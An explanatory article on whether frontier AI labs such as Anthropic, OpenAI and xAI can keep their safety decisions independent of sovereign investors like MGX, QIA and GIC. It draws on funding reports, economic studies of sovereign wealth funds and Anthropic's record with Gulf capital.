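# Can frontier AI labs keep safety independence while taking sovereign investment?

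## Sovereign investors, safety decisions and the ways one can reach the other

Frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. By the end of 2026, all three had foreign sovereign investors, meaning shareholders that a state owns or directs. The states are Abu Dhabi (one of the United Arab Emirates), Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, though not every one of them is in every lab. Can a lab take this money and still decide for itself when to delay a model, restrict it or refuse a customer?

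Suppose a lab finds in testing that its new model is very good at breaking into computer systems. The lab withholds general release and gives the model only to a few dozen organisations, which use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. This is a safety decision, meaning a choice to delay, restrict, monitor or refuse a model, customer, use or site because of the harm it could do. The lab gives up revenue, a rival may sell something similar in the meantime, and the lab must still pay for computing power. An ordinary shareholder might therefore want the model on sale. A state might want the same thing, or it might want something a pension fund would not ask for, such as early access for its own security services.

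Safety independence is a lab's ability to make safety decisions and keep to them against the wishes of an investor or a government. A lab that withholds a model on safety grounds in March and releases it in May, because a funding round is going badly and an investor has complained, has made a safety decision but not kept to it.

### Who the investors are

A sovereign wealth fund manages a state's savings. It typically holds small stakes in many companies that it does not run, and its managers are accountable for the return. Examples include GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), which is growing quickly. Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025) put QIA's assets at $524 billion in September 2025, and Zawya put them above $580 billion after Anthropic's funding round of May 2026.

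A state holding company differs from a fund in that it often has a controlling stake in the businesses it owns for the state, and expects a say in who runs them. Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, is closer to this type, with a majority of Singapore Airlines among its holdings. A lab might reasonably worry more about an owner used to appointing chief executives. But an investor's type predicts its behaviour only loosely. Temasek was one of some thirty investors listed when Anthropic (2026) announced the May round, and a holding company with a small stake in a lab is in much the same position as a fund with a small stake.

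MGX is the investor that matters most here because it owns part of all three labs, and it fits neither description well. Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, as a dedicated vehicle for AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). Its two founding partners launched it in 2024: Mubadala, a $385 billion sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group with links to the emirate's leadership. Its chair, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the brother of its president.

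In June 2026 MGX had just closed a fund of nearly $50 billion, with money from other sovereign funds in the region, global pension funds and large institutions. Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, argues that this makes MGX look less like a traditional Gulf fund and more like a global asset manager. That seems partly right, because outside investors expect a return, and MGX would have to answer to the pension funds if it gave one up to do the state a favour. But its chair is still the national security adviser, who has reasons to care about an AI lab that are unrelated to its share price. If MGX asks a lab for something, outsiders will struggle to tell which of the chair's two jobs prompted the request.

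Saudi Arabia holds its stake in xAI through Humain, an AI company backed by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

### Why labs want the money

Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May. Its initial public offering in November raised about $81 billion, which Chong (2026), in *‘IPO and beyond’*, calls the largest stock-market debut on record. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single private round, and xAI raised $20 billion. MGX took part in both.

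Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found roughly $900 billion of spending commitments in Anthropic's final prospectus, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 30. Counts based on the October filing were lower. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion in future leases, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. On any of these counts, the lab has promised to pay for capacity well before it has the customers to fill it. If it then withholds a model, revenue comes later but the payments are due on the same dates. One investor described Anthropic's position to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt (*UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic*, 2026).

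None of this shows that a lab needs state money in particular. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026) puts GIC's total investment at a little over $4.5 billion, about 3 percent of what Anthropic had raised. Another investor would very likely have taken GIC's shares if it had stayed away, since the public offering priced above its initial range even after Anthropic made it bigger.

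OpenAI had a harder time raising money that autumn. In early October it was in talks with MGX and the asset manager BlackRock about a $30 billion round, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*. A month later, *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, from the Chinese news site TMTPost, reported that the target had fallen by at least a third and that the valuation OpenAI was seeking had fallen from as much as $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion. It also reported that a group of Emirati investors including MGX was about to become the round's largest backer, with billions of dollars, while the technology investors SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing a few hundred million. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, covered the first instalment. It is harder for a lab to disappoint an investor that anchors a round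 others are hesitating over than one that supplies 3 percent of the money, even if the anchor investor owns a smaller share of the company.

### Six channels

How would a displeased investor actually reach the decision to withhold the model? There are six routes, and they differ in what they require.

1. Votes and board seats. Shareholders elect directors, and directors can replace the chief executive who withheld the model. Spark Capital, a venture firm, has a director on Anthropic's board, and that director can argue against a delay in the room where the board discusses it. A board observer is a weaker version: someone who may attend and read the papers but may not vote. Owning a lot of a company does not guarantee any of this. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic, in a class of shares that carries no vote on general matters.

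2. Consent rights. These let a shareholder block a listed corporate action, for example a new share issue or a sale of the company, until it agrees. An investor whose consent the lab needs for its next share issue could sit on the paperwork until the model goes on sale. The list will hardly ever mention models, so pressure by this route is indirect. Governments sometimes hold a much stronger form, the golden share, a tiny holding with special powers such as a veto.

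3. Information rights. A contract may entitle a shareholder to company information, from annual accounts up to technical briefings. A fund that receives a briefing on the withheld model learns what the model can do, and the government behind the fund may learn it too. No one has to lean on the lab for this to do harm. Part of the point of restricting a dangerous model is to restrict knowledge of how it works.

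4. Follow-on funding. This is money that an existing investor may or may not supply in a later round. MGX's share of the $122 billion round was its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI, and a lab that hopes for a sixth has a reason to avoid annoying MGX before MGX has said a word. Such influence needs no contract and leaves no document, so it is the hardest of the six to prove or rule out.

5. The investor's second role, as customer or data-centre host. In early November 2026 OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, with Mubadala among the partners, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes. The deals cover energy, investment and public services, and Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, notes that regional funds were discussing a place in OpenAI's financing at the same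 time. A ministry that has built its permit system on a lab's models can complain as a customer about a restriction it has no right to complain about as a shareholder. A state that hosts the data centre also controls the land, the power supply and the police.

6. The state's power over licences and contracts. A government can refuse an export licence, which is permission to send controlled goods such as advanced AI chips to another country. It can also cancel a contract or shut a company out of public work. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is among the risks that the company lists for investors in its filing, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports, and the Pentagon did not need to be a shareholder to have that dispute.

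A safeguard against one channel of influence can leave another open, as Anthropic's dealings with its suppliers show, though they involve no foreign state. Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and four other companies bought $26 billion of stock alongside the November offering, all of it non-voting. But Zinner points out that suppliers also have contracts that give them rights their shares do not. These contracts settle when Anthropic can draw financing, which delivery milestones unlock payments and what happens if the rent goes unpaid. Zinner adds that the existence of these rights is no evidence that a supplier has used them to press Anthropic. The same caution applies to states. An investor's leverage can often be found in filings, but evidence that the investor used it usually comes from a leak, a lawsuit or a public quarrel.

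Some investors are also connected to a lab in ways that its list of shareholders doesn't show. Abu Dhabi's MGX holds shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX, and Anthropic rents computing capacity in SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres. With partners, MGX has also bought a data-centre company, Aligned Data Centers. MGX probably can't tell SpaceX whom to rent to, but its SpaceX shares still give Abu Dhabi an indirect connection to Anthropic beyond its direct stake.

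### Independence from whom?

People use "independence" for at least three things in this debate, and a lab can have any one of them without the others.

Governments worry about labs' independence from foreign states. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), for example, reviews foreign stakes for national-security risk. A lab could satisfy every such reviewer by taking only American money, and then sell the hacking model because an American cloud company wanted it sold. It would also remain fully exposed to the American government, which has more power over an American lab than Abu Dhabi or Doha does.

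Independence from all investors depends on company structure, and Anthropic has gone a long way in this direction. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the co-founders hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust with no financial interest can elect most of the directors. The filing also warns that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so shareholders who read it have little reason to be surprised when the lab withholds a model. These measures do not constrain suppliers or licensing officials.

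No governance structure guarantees safe decisions, and founders who control their company can still make reckless ones. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and that Anthropic will slow the development of frontier models only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also reads the core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with Anthropic saying that it will lose to rivals if it fails. If that is correct, the strongest pressure on Anthropic's safety decisions comes from competition and its founders' strategy, and would remain even if every sovereign investor sold its stake.

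In principle, an investor can also push a lab towards caution. MGX said the money from Anthropic's $65 billion round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (interpretability is the study of how models produce their answers). But the phrase closely follows Anthropic's own press release about the round, so it is weak evidence of what MGX wants.

A lab has safety independence if its safety decisions stand when someone with money or power objects, whether the objector is foreign or domestic. A lab can be independent in this sense and still make poor safety decisions.

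### State-linked holdings at the end of 2026

The table lists the stakes publicly known as of late November 2026. "Undisclosed" marks any figure or term that neither the investor nor the lab has published.

| Investor | State | Lab | Round | Disclosed size | Known rights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QIA | Qatar | Anthropic | $13bn round, September 2025; $30bn round, February 2026; $65bn round, May 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | Zawya |
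| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic | Three rounds in under a year, including May 2026 as a co-lead | More than $4.5bn in all; about 1% (October 2026) | undisclosed | The Business Times; Chong |
| Temasek | Singapore | Anthropic | $65bn round, May 2026 | undisclosed | undisclosed | Anthropic |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | Anthropic | An earlier stake; $30bn round, February 2026, as a co-lead; $65bn round, May 2026; public offering, November 2026 | Stake undisclosed; paper gain of about $20bn | One vote per share on stock from the public offering; otherwise undisclosed | Varghese |
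| MGX | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | OpenAI | $122bn round, 2026, as a co-lead | undisclosed | undisclosed | Varghese |
| Emirati group including MGX | UAE | OpenAI | Round in progress, November 2026 | "Billions" of dollars, according to press reports | undisclosed | TMTPost |
| MGX | Abu Dhabi (UAE) | xAI/SpaceX | xAI's $20bn round, 2026; also SpaceX shares | undisclosed | undisclosed | Varghese |
| QIA | Qatar | xAI | $10bn round, September 2025 | undisclosed | undisclosed | Bloomberg |
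| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI | Before June 2026 | No figure in Semafor's report | undisclosed | Semafor |

Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports an MGX spokesperson's figure of about $20 billion in unrealised gains on Anthropic at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The offer price of $83 had valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, so the close implies about $1.76 trillion. MGX's holding must be worth more than the gain, so it is more than about 1.1 percent of Anthropic. That is in GIC's range, and less than a tenth of Amazon's stake unless MGX paid several billion dollars for its shares, which it may well have done. A 1 percent holder has less than 1 percent of the general vote, so neither state could use its votes alone to stop Anthropic from withholding anything.

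The rights column is nearly empty, but a blank does not mean that an investor has no rights. Investors in large private rounds commonly negotiate information rights, which companies seldom publish. Chris Emanuel, who heads technology investment at GIC, says that the fund's partnership with Anthropic goes beyond capital and that GIC uses its global network to help the company expand.

Private investors usually lose their information rights when a company lists on the stock market. American securities rules also bar a listed company from giving material information to favoured shareholders before the rest of the market, unless those shareholders agree to keep it confidential. Anthropic has been under those rules since November. OpenAI is still private, so any briefings for its state-linked shareholders are a matter between them and the company.

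## What sovereign investors did in other industries: the large studies

The labs and funds rarely publish the rights attached to these stakes, so the nearest evidence on how a sovereign investor behaves is its record in other companies. Economists have studied that record closely since the 2008 financial crisis, when Gulf and Asian funds bought into struggling Western banks. They usually look at how a company's share price moves when a fund buys in and how its profits and sales develop afterwards.

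### The sovereign wealth fund discount

Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson (2015), in *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount*, compared 1,018 purchases of shares in listed companies by 19 sovereign funds between 1980 and 2012, worth $352 billion, with 5,975 purchases by private financial firms from the same countries. Their main measure is the abnormal return, the part of a share's price movement that the movement of the whole market does not explain. Over the three days around the announcement, it averaged 0.84 percent when a sovereign fund bought and 4.82 percent when a private financial firm did.

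Much of that gap comes from the size of the stakes and companies rather than from government ownership. Sovereign funds tend to buy smaller stakes in much larger companies, where one purchase matters less. The researchers therefore paired 558 of the sovereign purchases with private purchases in similar companies on similar terms. In this comparison, the abnormal return was 0.50 percent for the sovereign purchases and 1.81 percent for the private ones. The difference of 1.31 points is the discount in the paper's title, and it comes to more than $60 million for the average company. The estimate is uncertain, since an earlier draft of the paper put the gap at 2.67 points.

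The market's discount for sovereign buyers has at least two possible explanations. The funds may be too passive, leaving bad managers in place for fear of a political row, or the governments behind them may want things from the company that other shareholders do not. If passivity were the cause, the discount should shrink when a fund takes a large stake and a board seat. Bortolotti and colleagues found that the discount instead grew with the size of the stake where the fund had also appointed a director, and where the government had a hand in the fund's individual investments. When a politically controlled fund took a majority, the market's reaction was worse by 27.5 points, but that estimate must rest on a handful of deals, because sovereign funds of any kind took control in only 38 of the purchases.

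The researchers sorted the funds using scores that the economist Edwin Truman published in 2008, on questions such as whether a fund's managers choose its specific investments. The sample includes three funds that now own part of a frontier lab, and Mubadala, which co-founded MGX. Norway's fund is included here to give a sense of scale.

| Fund | Purchases in the sample | Average stake bought | Purchases that brought a board seat | Political control (0 = none, 3 = most) |
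|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC (Singapore) | 102 | 7.0% | 3.7% | 1 |
| Temasek (Singapore) | 196 | 19.1% | 5.9% | 1 |
| QIA (Qatar) | 66 | 11.0% | 9.9% | 3 |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | 16 | 33.8% | 0% | 2.5 |
| Government Pension Fund Global (Norway) | 402 | 0.3% | 0% | 0 |

On these scores, Singapore's funds are fairly well insulated from their government, and the two Gulf funds are not. The scores date from 2008, before MGX existed, and the funds may have changed since. Mubadala bought the largest average stakes of any fund in the study, yet the researchers found no directors that it had appointed.

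Norway's fund weakens the political explanation of the discount. It has one of the best reputations for independence, and Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that its purchases carry no discount. But dropping Norway from their paired comparison barely changes the gap, which is 1.39 points over the remaining 261 pairs and 1.31 over all 558. By subtraction, the gap for Norway's own purchases is about 1.2 points. If one of the least political funds gets nearly the same discount as the others, something besides politics is probably producing part of it.

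The estimated discount was also 5.28 points when a fund bought at home, where its own government writes the regulations, compared with 0.54 points when it bought abroad. The Gulf and Singaporean stakes in the labs are all foreign purchases, so the smaller estimate is the relevant one.

In the three years after a sovereign fund bought in, return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) fell by 1.76 points, while it rose by 0.87 points in the paired companies. Sales growth fell by 8.9 points in the companies with sovereign investment and rose by 3.4 points in the paired companies. The direction of these differences seems more trustworthy than their size, because the samples shrink to 266 and 189 observations by the third year and the results vary widely from year to year. The gap in sales growth, for example, almost disappears in year two. The earlier draft also found no long-run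 difference in how the shares performed.

In *Taming Leviathan*, Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss (2017) found a discount of 1.11 points for funds from democracies and 1.57 for funds from autocracies. Autocracies' funds were received better when they looked passive, by buying small stakes, investing through subsidiaries and avoiding control, yet they did these things less often than democracies' funds. In 2017 the authors took this as a strong sign that autocracies' funds value the ability to influence companies. In a later version they wrote only that these funds would gain from reducing political risk. The later wording is safer, because a fund may take a big direct stake simply to get a bigger share of the profits.

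### Active owners or passive ones?

*Firm values and sovereign wealth fund investments* (Dewenter, Han and Malatesta, 2010) covers much the same purchases but reaches a more favourable view. In its sample of 227 purchases and 45 sales, share prices rose by about 1.5 percent over three days when a fund bought, and fell when one sold. The gain from a purchase increased with the size of the stake up to a point and then declined. The paper explains this as a trade-off in which a large owner watches the managers and lobbies for the company, but a very large one can also exploit it.

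They also looked for evidence of what the funds did after buying. Slightly more than half of the companies had at least one event that suggested monitoring or influence. The authors counted monitoring, government actions, and "network transactions", meaning dealings that tie the company to the fund's other holdings. According to *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Target Firms*, a later article, about a third of the companies had network transactions, and in cross-border deals those companies' shares did better over the long run. Without a count for similar private investors, it is hard to tell whether half is a high share.

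Kotter and Lel (2011), in *Friends or Foes?*, analysed 417 sovereign fund purchases between 1980 and 2009 and found no substantial long-run effect on company performance or governance. Share prices rose 2.25 percent over three days, and transparent funds moved them more than opaque ones. Kotter and Lel concluded that sovereign funds resemble ordinary passive institutions. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the difference between these findings and their own to the choice of comparison group. Kotter and Lel compared each company with others of the same country, industry and profitability, whether or not anyone had just bought into them, while Bortolotti and colleagues compared it with companies that a private investor had just bought into. If any big new shareholder tends to improve a company somewhat, only the second comparison will show when a sovereign fund fails to do so.

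Nuno Fernandes (2011) reported a premium rather than a discount. Across 8,000 companies in 58 countries, those with sovereign owners had higher values and better operating performance. The funds may have picked good companies to begin with. Fernandes partly addressed this by comparing companies before and after large purchases, and found that they expanded abroad and raised more capital after the fund invested.

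*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) compares funds whose management includes politicians with funds that rely on outside managers. The 2009 working paper used 2,662 investments. The politicians' funds were much more likely to invest at home. They also bought into industries whose shares were already expensive relative to earnings, and those valuations fell over the following year, while valuations rose in the industries the outside managers chose. MGX belongs in the political group because a national security adviser chairs it. An investor that follows its government's enthusiasms will pay a high price for a stake in a fashionable industry, but a lab benefits from this only while the enthusiasm lasts.

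Work since 2023 has mostly made the averages look less meaningful. Borisova (2025), in *Heterogeneity and internationalization of government investments*, compared 67,464 purchases by governments and private buyers over four decades and distinguished between 129 government buyers. Both the choice of companies and the effect on their value varied with the type of buyer, so a single figure for "sovereign" investors, including the 1.31 points, hides much of this variation. *The impact of SWF ownership on firm performance in pre- and post-COVID-19* (2025), a student thesis on 1,360 companies and so a weaker source, also examines the funds separately and credits active owners such as New Zealand's fund with raising profitability.

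Cumming and Monteiro's *Sovereign wealth fund investment in venture capital* comes closer to the case of AI start-ups. It examines 538 sovereign investments in venture capital, private equity and real-asset funds between 1995 and 2020. Sovereign investors took longer to get their money out and earned less, especially in venture capital, and sovereign funds with a strategic mandate did worse than those that only save. Strategic funds may do worse because they accept lower returns in exchange for something else, or because they choose investments badly.

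### Knowledge that flows back to the investor's country

A shareholder can learn from a company without interfering in its management. The best statistical evidence on this concerns corporate investors in start-ups, not state funds. In *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024) traced the investments of 344 foreign companies from 32 countries in American start-ups between 1976 and 2015, and used patents to track the flow of knowledge.

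The researchers found that countries tended to invest in technologies in which they lagged behind the United States. They then took each country's first investment in a start-up in a given technology, and compared the country's patenting in that field with its patenting in a similar field where it had never invested. After the investment, patent applications rose by 17 percent relative to the comparison field, and citations to American patents in the field rose by 31 percent. The two fields had shown no significant difference in the five years before the investment. The gains extended beyond the investing company to other companies in its country. They were larger in fields that depend heavily on basic research, and in fields where the American government has put some patents under secrecy orders. The effects were especially large in the Chinese subsample, though it is small and recent.

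Akcigit and colleagues warn that these findings are correlations. A government that decides to catch up in a technology may encourage its companies to buy American start-ups and also pay for research at home, and patents will then rise even if its companies learn nothing from the start-ups. This concern applies fairly strongly to Abu Dhabi, which set up MGX as part of a larger plan to become an AI power. The results were much the same when the researchers used a similar country that had not invested as the comparison. That rules out a worldwide boom in the field as the explanation, but not a national push that began in the same year as the investment.

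This effect may be weaker for a state fund, because a savings fund like GIC has portfolio managers, while Toyota or Samsung has engineers who can use what they learn from an investment. But G42, which co-founded MGX, and Humain are AI companies and have much closer access to engineers than GIC does. The effect also spread to other companies in the investor's country, which suggests that the shareholder doesn't have to use the knowledge itself.

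But patents are a poor measure of what a lab would want to protect. A lab's training methods, its unreleased models and its list of what a dangerous model can do mostly don't appear in patents. A leak of these would not show up in patent data, so the 17 percent figure doesn't show how likely one is. American officials worried in particular about foreign investors learning through board observer seats, and patent counts cannot show how investors got the knowledge.

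American start-ups also patented more in technologies that received more foreign investment, perhaps because the money let them pursue work they could not otherwise afford. The full paper, *Fencing off Silicon Valley* (2024), models the trade-off between these gains and the leak of knowledge abroad, and concludes that the American government may still do best to make such investments more expensive. A lab weighing the same trade-off for itself would be less likely to decide against the investment, because it gets the money while the country as a whole bears much of the harm from the leak.

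### The Santiago Principles and the funds' reply

The funds respond to this kind of suspicion by saying that they invest for returns. In 2008, when Western governments were considering restrictions on sovereign funds, a group of states that had such funds, including Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, put this in writing. With help from the International Monetary Fund, they agreed on 24 voluntary rules called the Santiago Principles. Under these rules, a fund should make investment decisions on economic and financial grounds and disclose any other considerations that affect them. It should not use privileged information or improper influence from its government to compete with private investors. It should use its shareholder rights to protect the financial value of its investment.

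A fund that kept these rules would not ask a lab for early access to a model on behalf of its country's security services. The rules would still let it press the lab to sell a withheld model for financial reasons. The code addresses the fear that states will not act like ordinary investors, but much of the pressure on safety decisions comes from the normal behavior of ordinary investors.

Compliance with the Santiago Principles is largely self-reported. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, the funds' own association, has asked members to publish a self-assessment every three years since 2016. Its secretariat checks that members complete the assessment, but there is no external oversight, according to the forum's *Self-Assessment FAQs*, though some funds hire an outside auditor. The forum's page on the *Santiago Principles* says that each member applies the rules in its own way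 and that practices are not necessarily comparable between funds. SovereigNet's *Santiago Principle Self-Assessments*, a university review of the results, likewise found no single model of compliance, or even a few common ones.

The research firm Global SWF rates 200 state-owned investors, including pension funds, every July. In its *2026 GSR Scoreboard* (2026), the average score rose slightly to 60 percent, while the part for governance and transparency stayed flat. Bernama (2026) reported that nine institutions met all 25 indicators. A high score is better evidence about a fund's paperwork than about what its chairman asks for in private meetings.

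The funds' reply still has real support. In a defence of the code, the forum treats distance from politics as a condition of investing well, and Kotter and Lel's results fit that account. Even Bortolotti, Fotak and Loss acknowledge that the field has no real consensus and that several scholars regard sovereign funds as purely economic investors. Rose, in *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance*, describes the funds, except Norway's, as almost entirely disengaged from the governance of American companies. The funds also have a strong motive for restraint, because one that became known for pressuring an American company would have trouble buying into the next.

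### From banks and factories to a lab

None of these economists measured safety decisions, and their measures can't be used to infer them. If a fund pushed a lab to release a model the lab had withheld, and revenue rose, the fund would look like a good owner by Fernandes's measure, while a fund that backed the delay would look like a bad one. Knowing whether sovereign funds raise or lower a company's value would therefore not show whether labs can keep their safety independence.

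The companies in the discount study also differed from frontier AI labs. All of them were listed on a stock market, about 30 percent were financial companies and 6 percent were in technology. Almost half of the purchases took place during a banking crisis. Bortolotti and colleagues expect political pressure to be stronger in unlisted companies, which disclose less and have no market monitoring, but they had no data to test this. Their expectation would apply to OpenAI, which is still private. Sovereign funds have meanwhile invested more in unlisted companies, buying into technology companies at an early stage and in some cases setting up their own venture arms, as the think tank OMFIF described in *Sovereign funds are becoming the new venture capitalists* (2025).

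A less obvious difference, which may matter more, is that only 13 percent of the sovereign purchases put new money into the company. In most of the rest, the fund bought existing shares, so the company received nothing and had no reason to hope for more. In the labs' private rounds, the fund's cash goes to the lab, which will probably want more of it. The studies are therefore a reasonable guide to what a fund can do with its votes, but they offer very little evidence about follow-on funding.

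Sovereign investors can also gain influence through business dealings, which counts of board seats miss. Sovereign funds buying abroad took a board seat in fewer than 7 percent of cases, against 29 percent for comparable private investors. Bortolotti and colleagues use Mubadala's investment in General Electric as their example of a political agenda. In 2009 Mubadala announced that it held about 0.6 percent of GE and meant to become one of its ten largest shareholders. In 2010 the two companies set up a joint finance venture in Abu Dhabi with equal commitments of capital, as part of the emirate's plan to build a financial sector and train its citizens. Moody's later found the venture's profitability modest. The researchers believe GE agreed to it in return for the investment, but they have no document to prove this, and GE may simply have misjudged the business. Still, a holding of 0.6 percent,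 smaller than MGX's in Anthropic, appears to have come with a sizeable commercial favour.

Companies can receive favours too. In *The Impact of Foreign Government Investments*, Sojli and Tham (2011) studied large American stakes in which the fund meant to engage actively with management. These companies beat the market in the short and long term, and Sojli and Tham attribute part of the gain to contracts from the government of the fund's home country. The sample excludes passive investments, which are the majority, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens. For a lab, such a contract would be welcome revenue, but the fund's government could later take it away.

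## Anthropic: from refusing Saudi money to taking Gulf and Singaporean capital

State money first became a public issue for Anthropic through the bankruptcy of the crypto exchange FTX. FTX had bought $500 million of Anthropic's shares in 2021, and its administrators needed to sell them to repay customers. By March 2024 the stake was 7.84 percent of Anthropic and worth about $1 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic weighs slate of sovereign wealth funds*, and Anthropic was considering several sovereign funds as buyers. It had already ruled out Saudi Arabia. The Block, citing CNBC's anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic's executives gave national security as the reason.

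The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors* explains that Anthropic could enforce this because its founders had the right to reject buyers, even though they were not running the sale. On CNBC's account, the company used this safeguard.

Anthropic did not use it against Abu Dhabi. FTX sold two-thirds of its stake that month to about two dozen buyers for $880 million. According to Data Center Dynamics, the largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which the government of Abu Dhabi owns. ATIC paid $500 million, or $30 a share. FTX sold about 5.2 percent of Anthropic, two-thirds of its 7.84 percent stake, and ATIC bought 57 percent of that, or roughly 3 percent of the company. That is about three times the share GIC held in October 2026, after investing in three rounds.

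According to Semafor, Anthropic ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds and then backtracked. The FTX sale doesn't quite fit that account, since Anthropic excluded Saudi Arabia but let Abu Dhabi become a sizeable shareholder. Public reports don't explain why the national security objection applied to one and not the other. Unlike in later deals, ATIC's $500 million went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic, which therefore had no reason to keep ATIC happy in the hope of further investment.

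### The July 2025 memo

Sixteen months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message and published its contents in July 2025. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the decision an ethical reversal. Amodei wrote that the investment would "enrich dictators", and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as adding, "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it."

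Amodei began his case for taking the money anyway by estimating that $100 billion or more was available in the Middle East. Without it, he wrote, Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". This assumes that Anthropic ought to stay on the frontier. The company was founded on the bet that a safety-minded lab can do more good as one of the leaders than from behind. Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger will not be persuaded by the rest of the argument, because they would not see a slower Anthropic as a great loss.

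According to WIRED, Amodei wanted to limit investors to "narrowly scoped" financial stakes. This seems to mean that the fund would supply money and share in the profits but have no say in how the company is run. Such terms would exclude votes, board seats and consent rights. They might also exclude information rights, depending on the wording, which Anthropic has not published.

Amodei then distinguished taking Gulf money from building data centres in the Gulf, which he opposed. An authoritarian government that hosts the chips could use them for its own ends, or threaten to. The distinction seems sound, but it is harder to maintain if the investor wants both, and Gulf governments have tied investment to chip supplies in their dealings with Washington.

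The last step answers the charge of hypocrisy. Anthropic had argued that no American lab should hand this kind of advantage to authoritarian states. Amodei replied that a company can press for a rule that binds everyone and still decline to follow it alone if it isn't adopted. Similarly, a factory owner may lobby for a pollution limit and keep polluting until it passes, because stopping alone would ruin the owner and leave the air about as dirty as before.

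How well the argument that Gulf states could invest in rivals instead justifies taking their money depends on the harm. If the worry is that Gulf states will profit from AI, Anthropic's refusal would change little, since they can buy into OpenAI and xAI, although MGX could not have counted on making $20 billion elsewhere. If the worry is that a Gulf state will gain influence over Anthropic, the argument fails, because only Anthropic can give it that influence, whatever rivals do.

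Amodei himself recognized this problem with follow-on funding. He warned that the hope of investment in later rounds would give the funds "some soft power" over the company and make their requests harder to refuse. "Narrowly scoped" terms don't protect against this pressure, because it comes from money the funds have not yet invested.

### Qatar, Singapore and Abu Dhabi buy in

Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, was the first Gulf fund to invest directly in Anthropic. About six weeks after the memo leaked, Anthropic named it among the "significant investors" in a $13 billion round that valued the company at $183 billion. Singapore's GIC invested in the same round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored, which is accurate for money paid to the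 company itself.

In February 2026, GIC led a $30 billion round with the technology investor Coatue at a $380 billion valuation, which it presented as building on its September investment (GIC, 2026). Anthropic (2026) listed MGX as one of five co-leads, and QIA and Temasek among the other investors. Four state investors from three countries therefore took part in the round. In May, GIC co-led the $65 billion round, and MGX and Temasek invested again.

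Anthropic's announcements do not name every state investor. The May announcement omits QIA, but Darasha reports in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* that the fund took part, for its third consecutive round. The September list also omits MGX, although Varghese reports that it already held a stake when it co-led the February round.

MGX's earlier stake may be the most important part of its holding. Two days before the February announcement, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide hundreds of millions of dollars. That amount cannot explain the paper gain of about $20 billion that MGX reported in November. Anthropic's value had risen from $380 billion to about $1.76 trillion, so a dollar invested in February was worth at most $4.63, and somewhat less after dilution. At that rate,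 $900 million would have gained about $3 billion, and a $20 billion gain would have required an investment of at least $5.5 billion. The shares bought in May had less than doubled in value. Either MGX invested far more in February than the talks suggested, or it made most of its gain on shares it had bought earlier at lower prices. Abu Dhabi may have passed some of the old FTX shares to MGX, but that is a guess.

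The 2026 rounds also tested the memo's claim about capital. Between September 2025 and May 2026 Anthropic raised $108 billion, about as much as Amodei had estimated for the whole Middle East, and the amounts known to have come from state investors are small. The total for GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, is a little over $4.5 billion. In hindsight, Anthropic could probably have stayed on the frontier without money from Qatar or Abu Dhabi.

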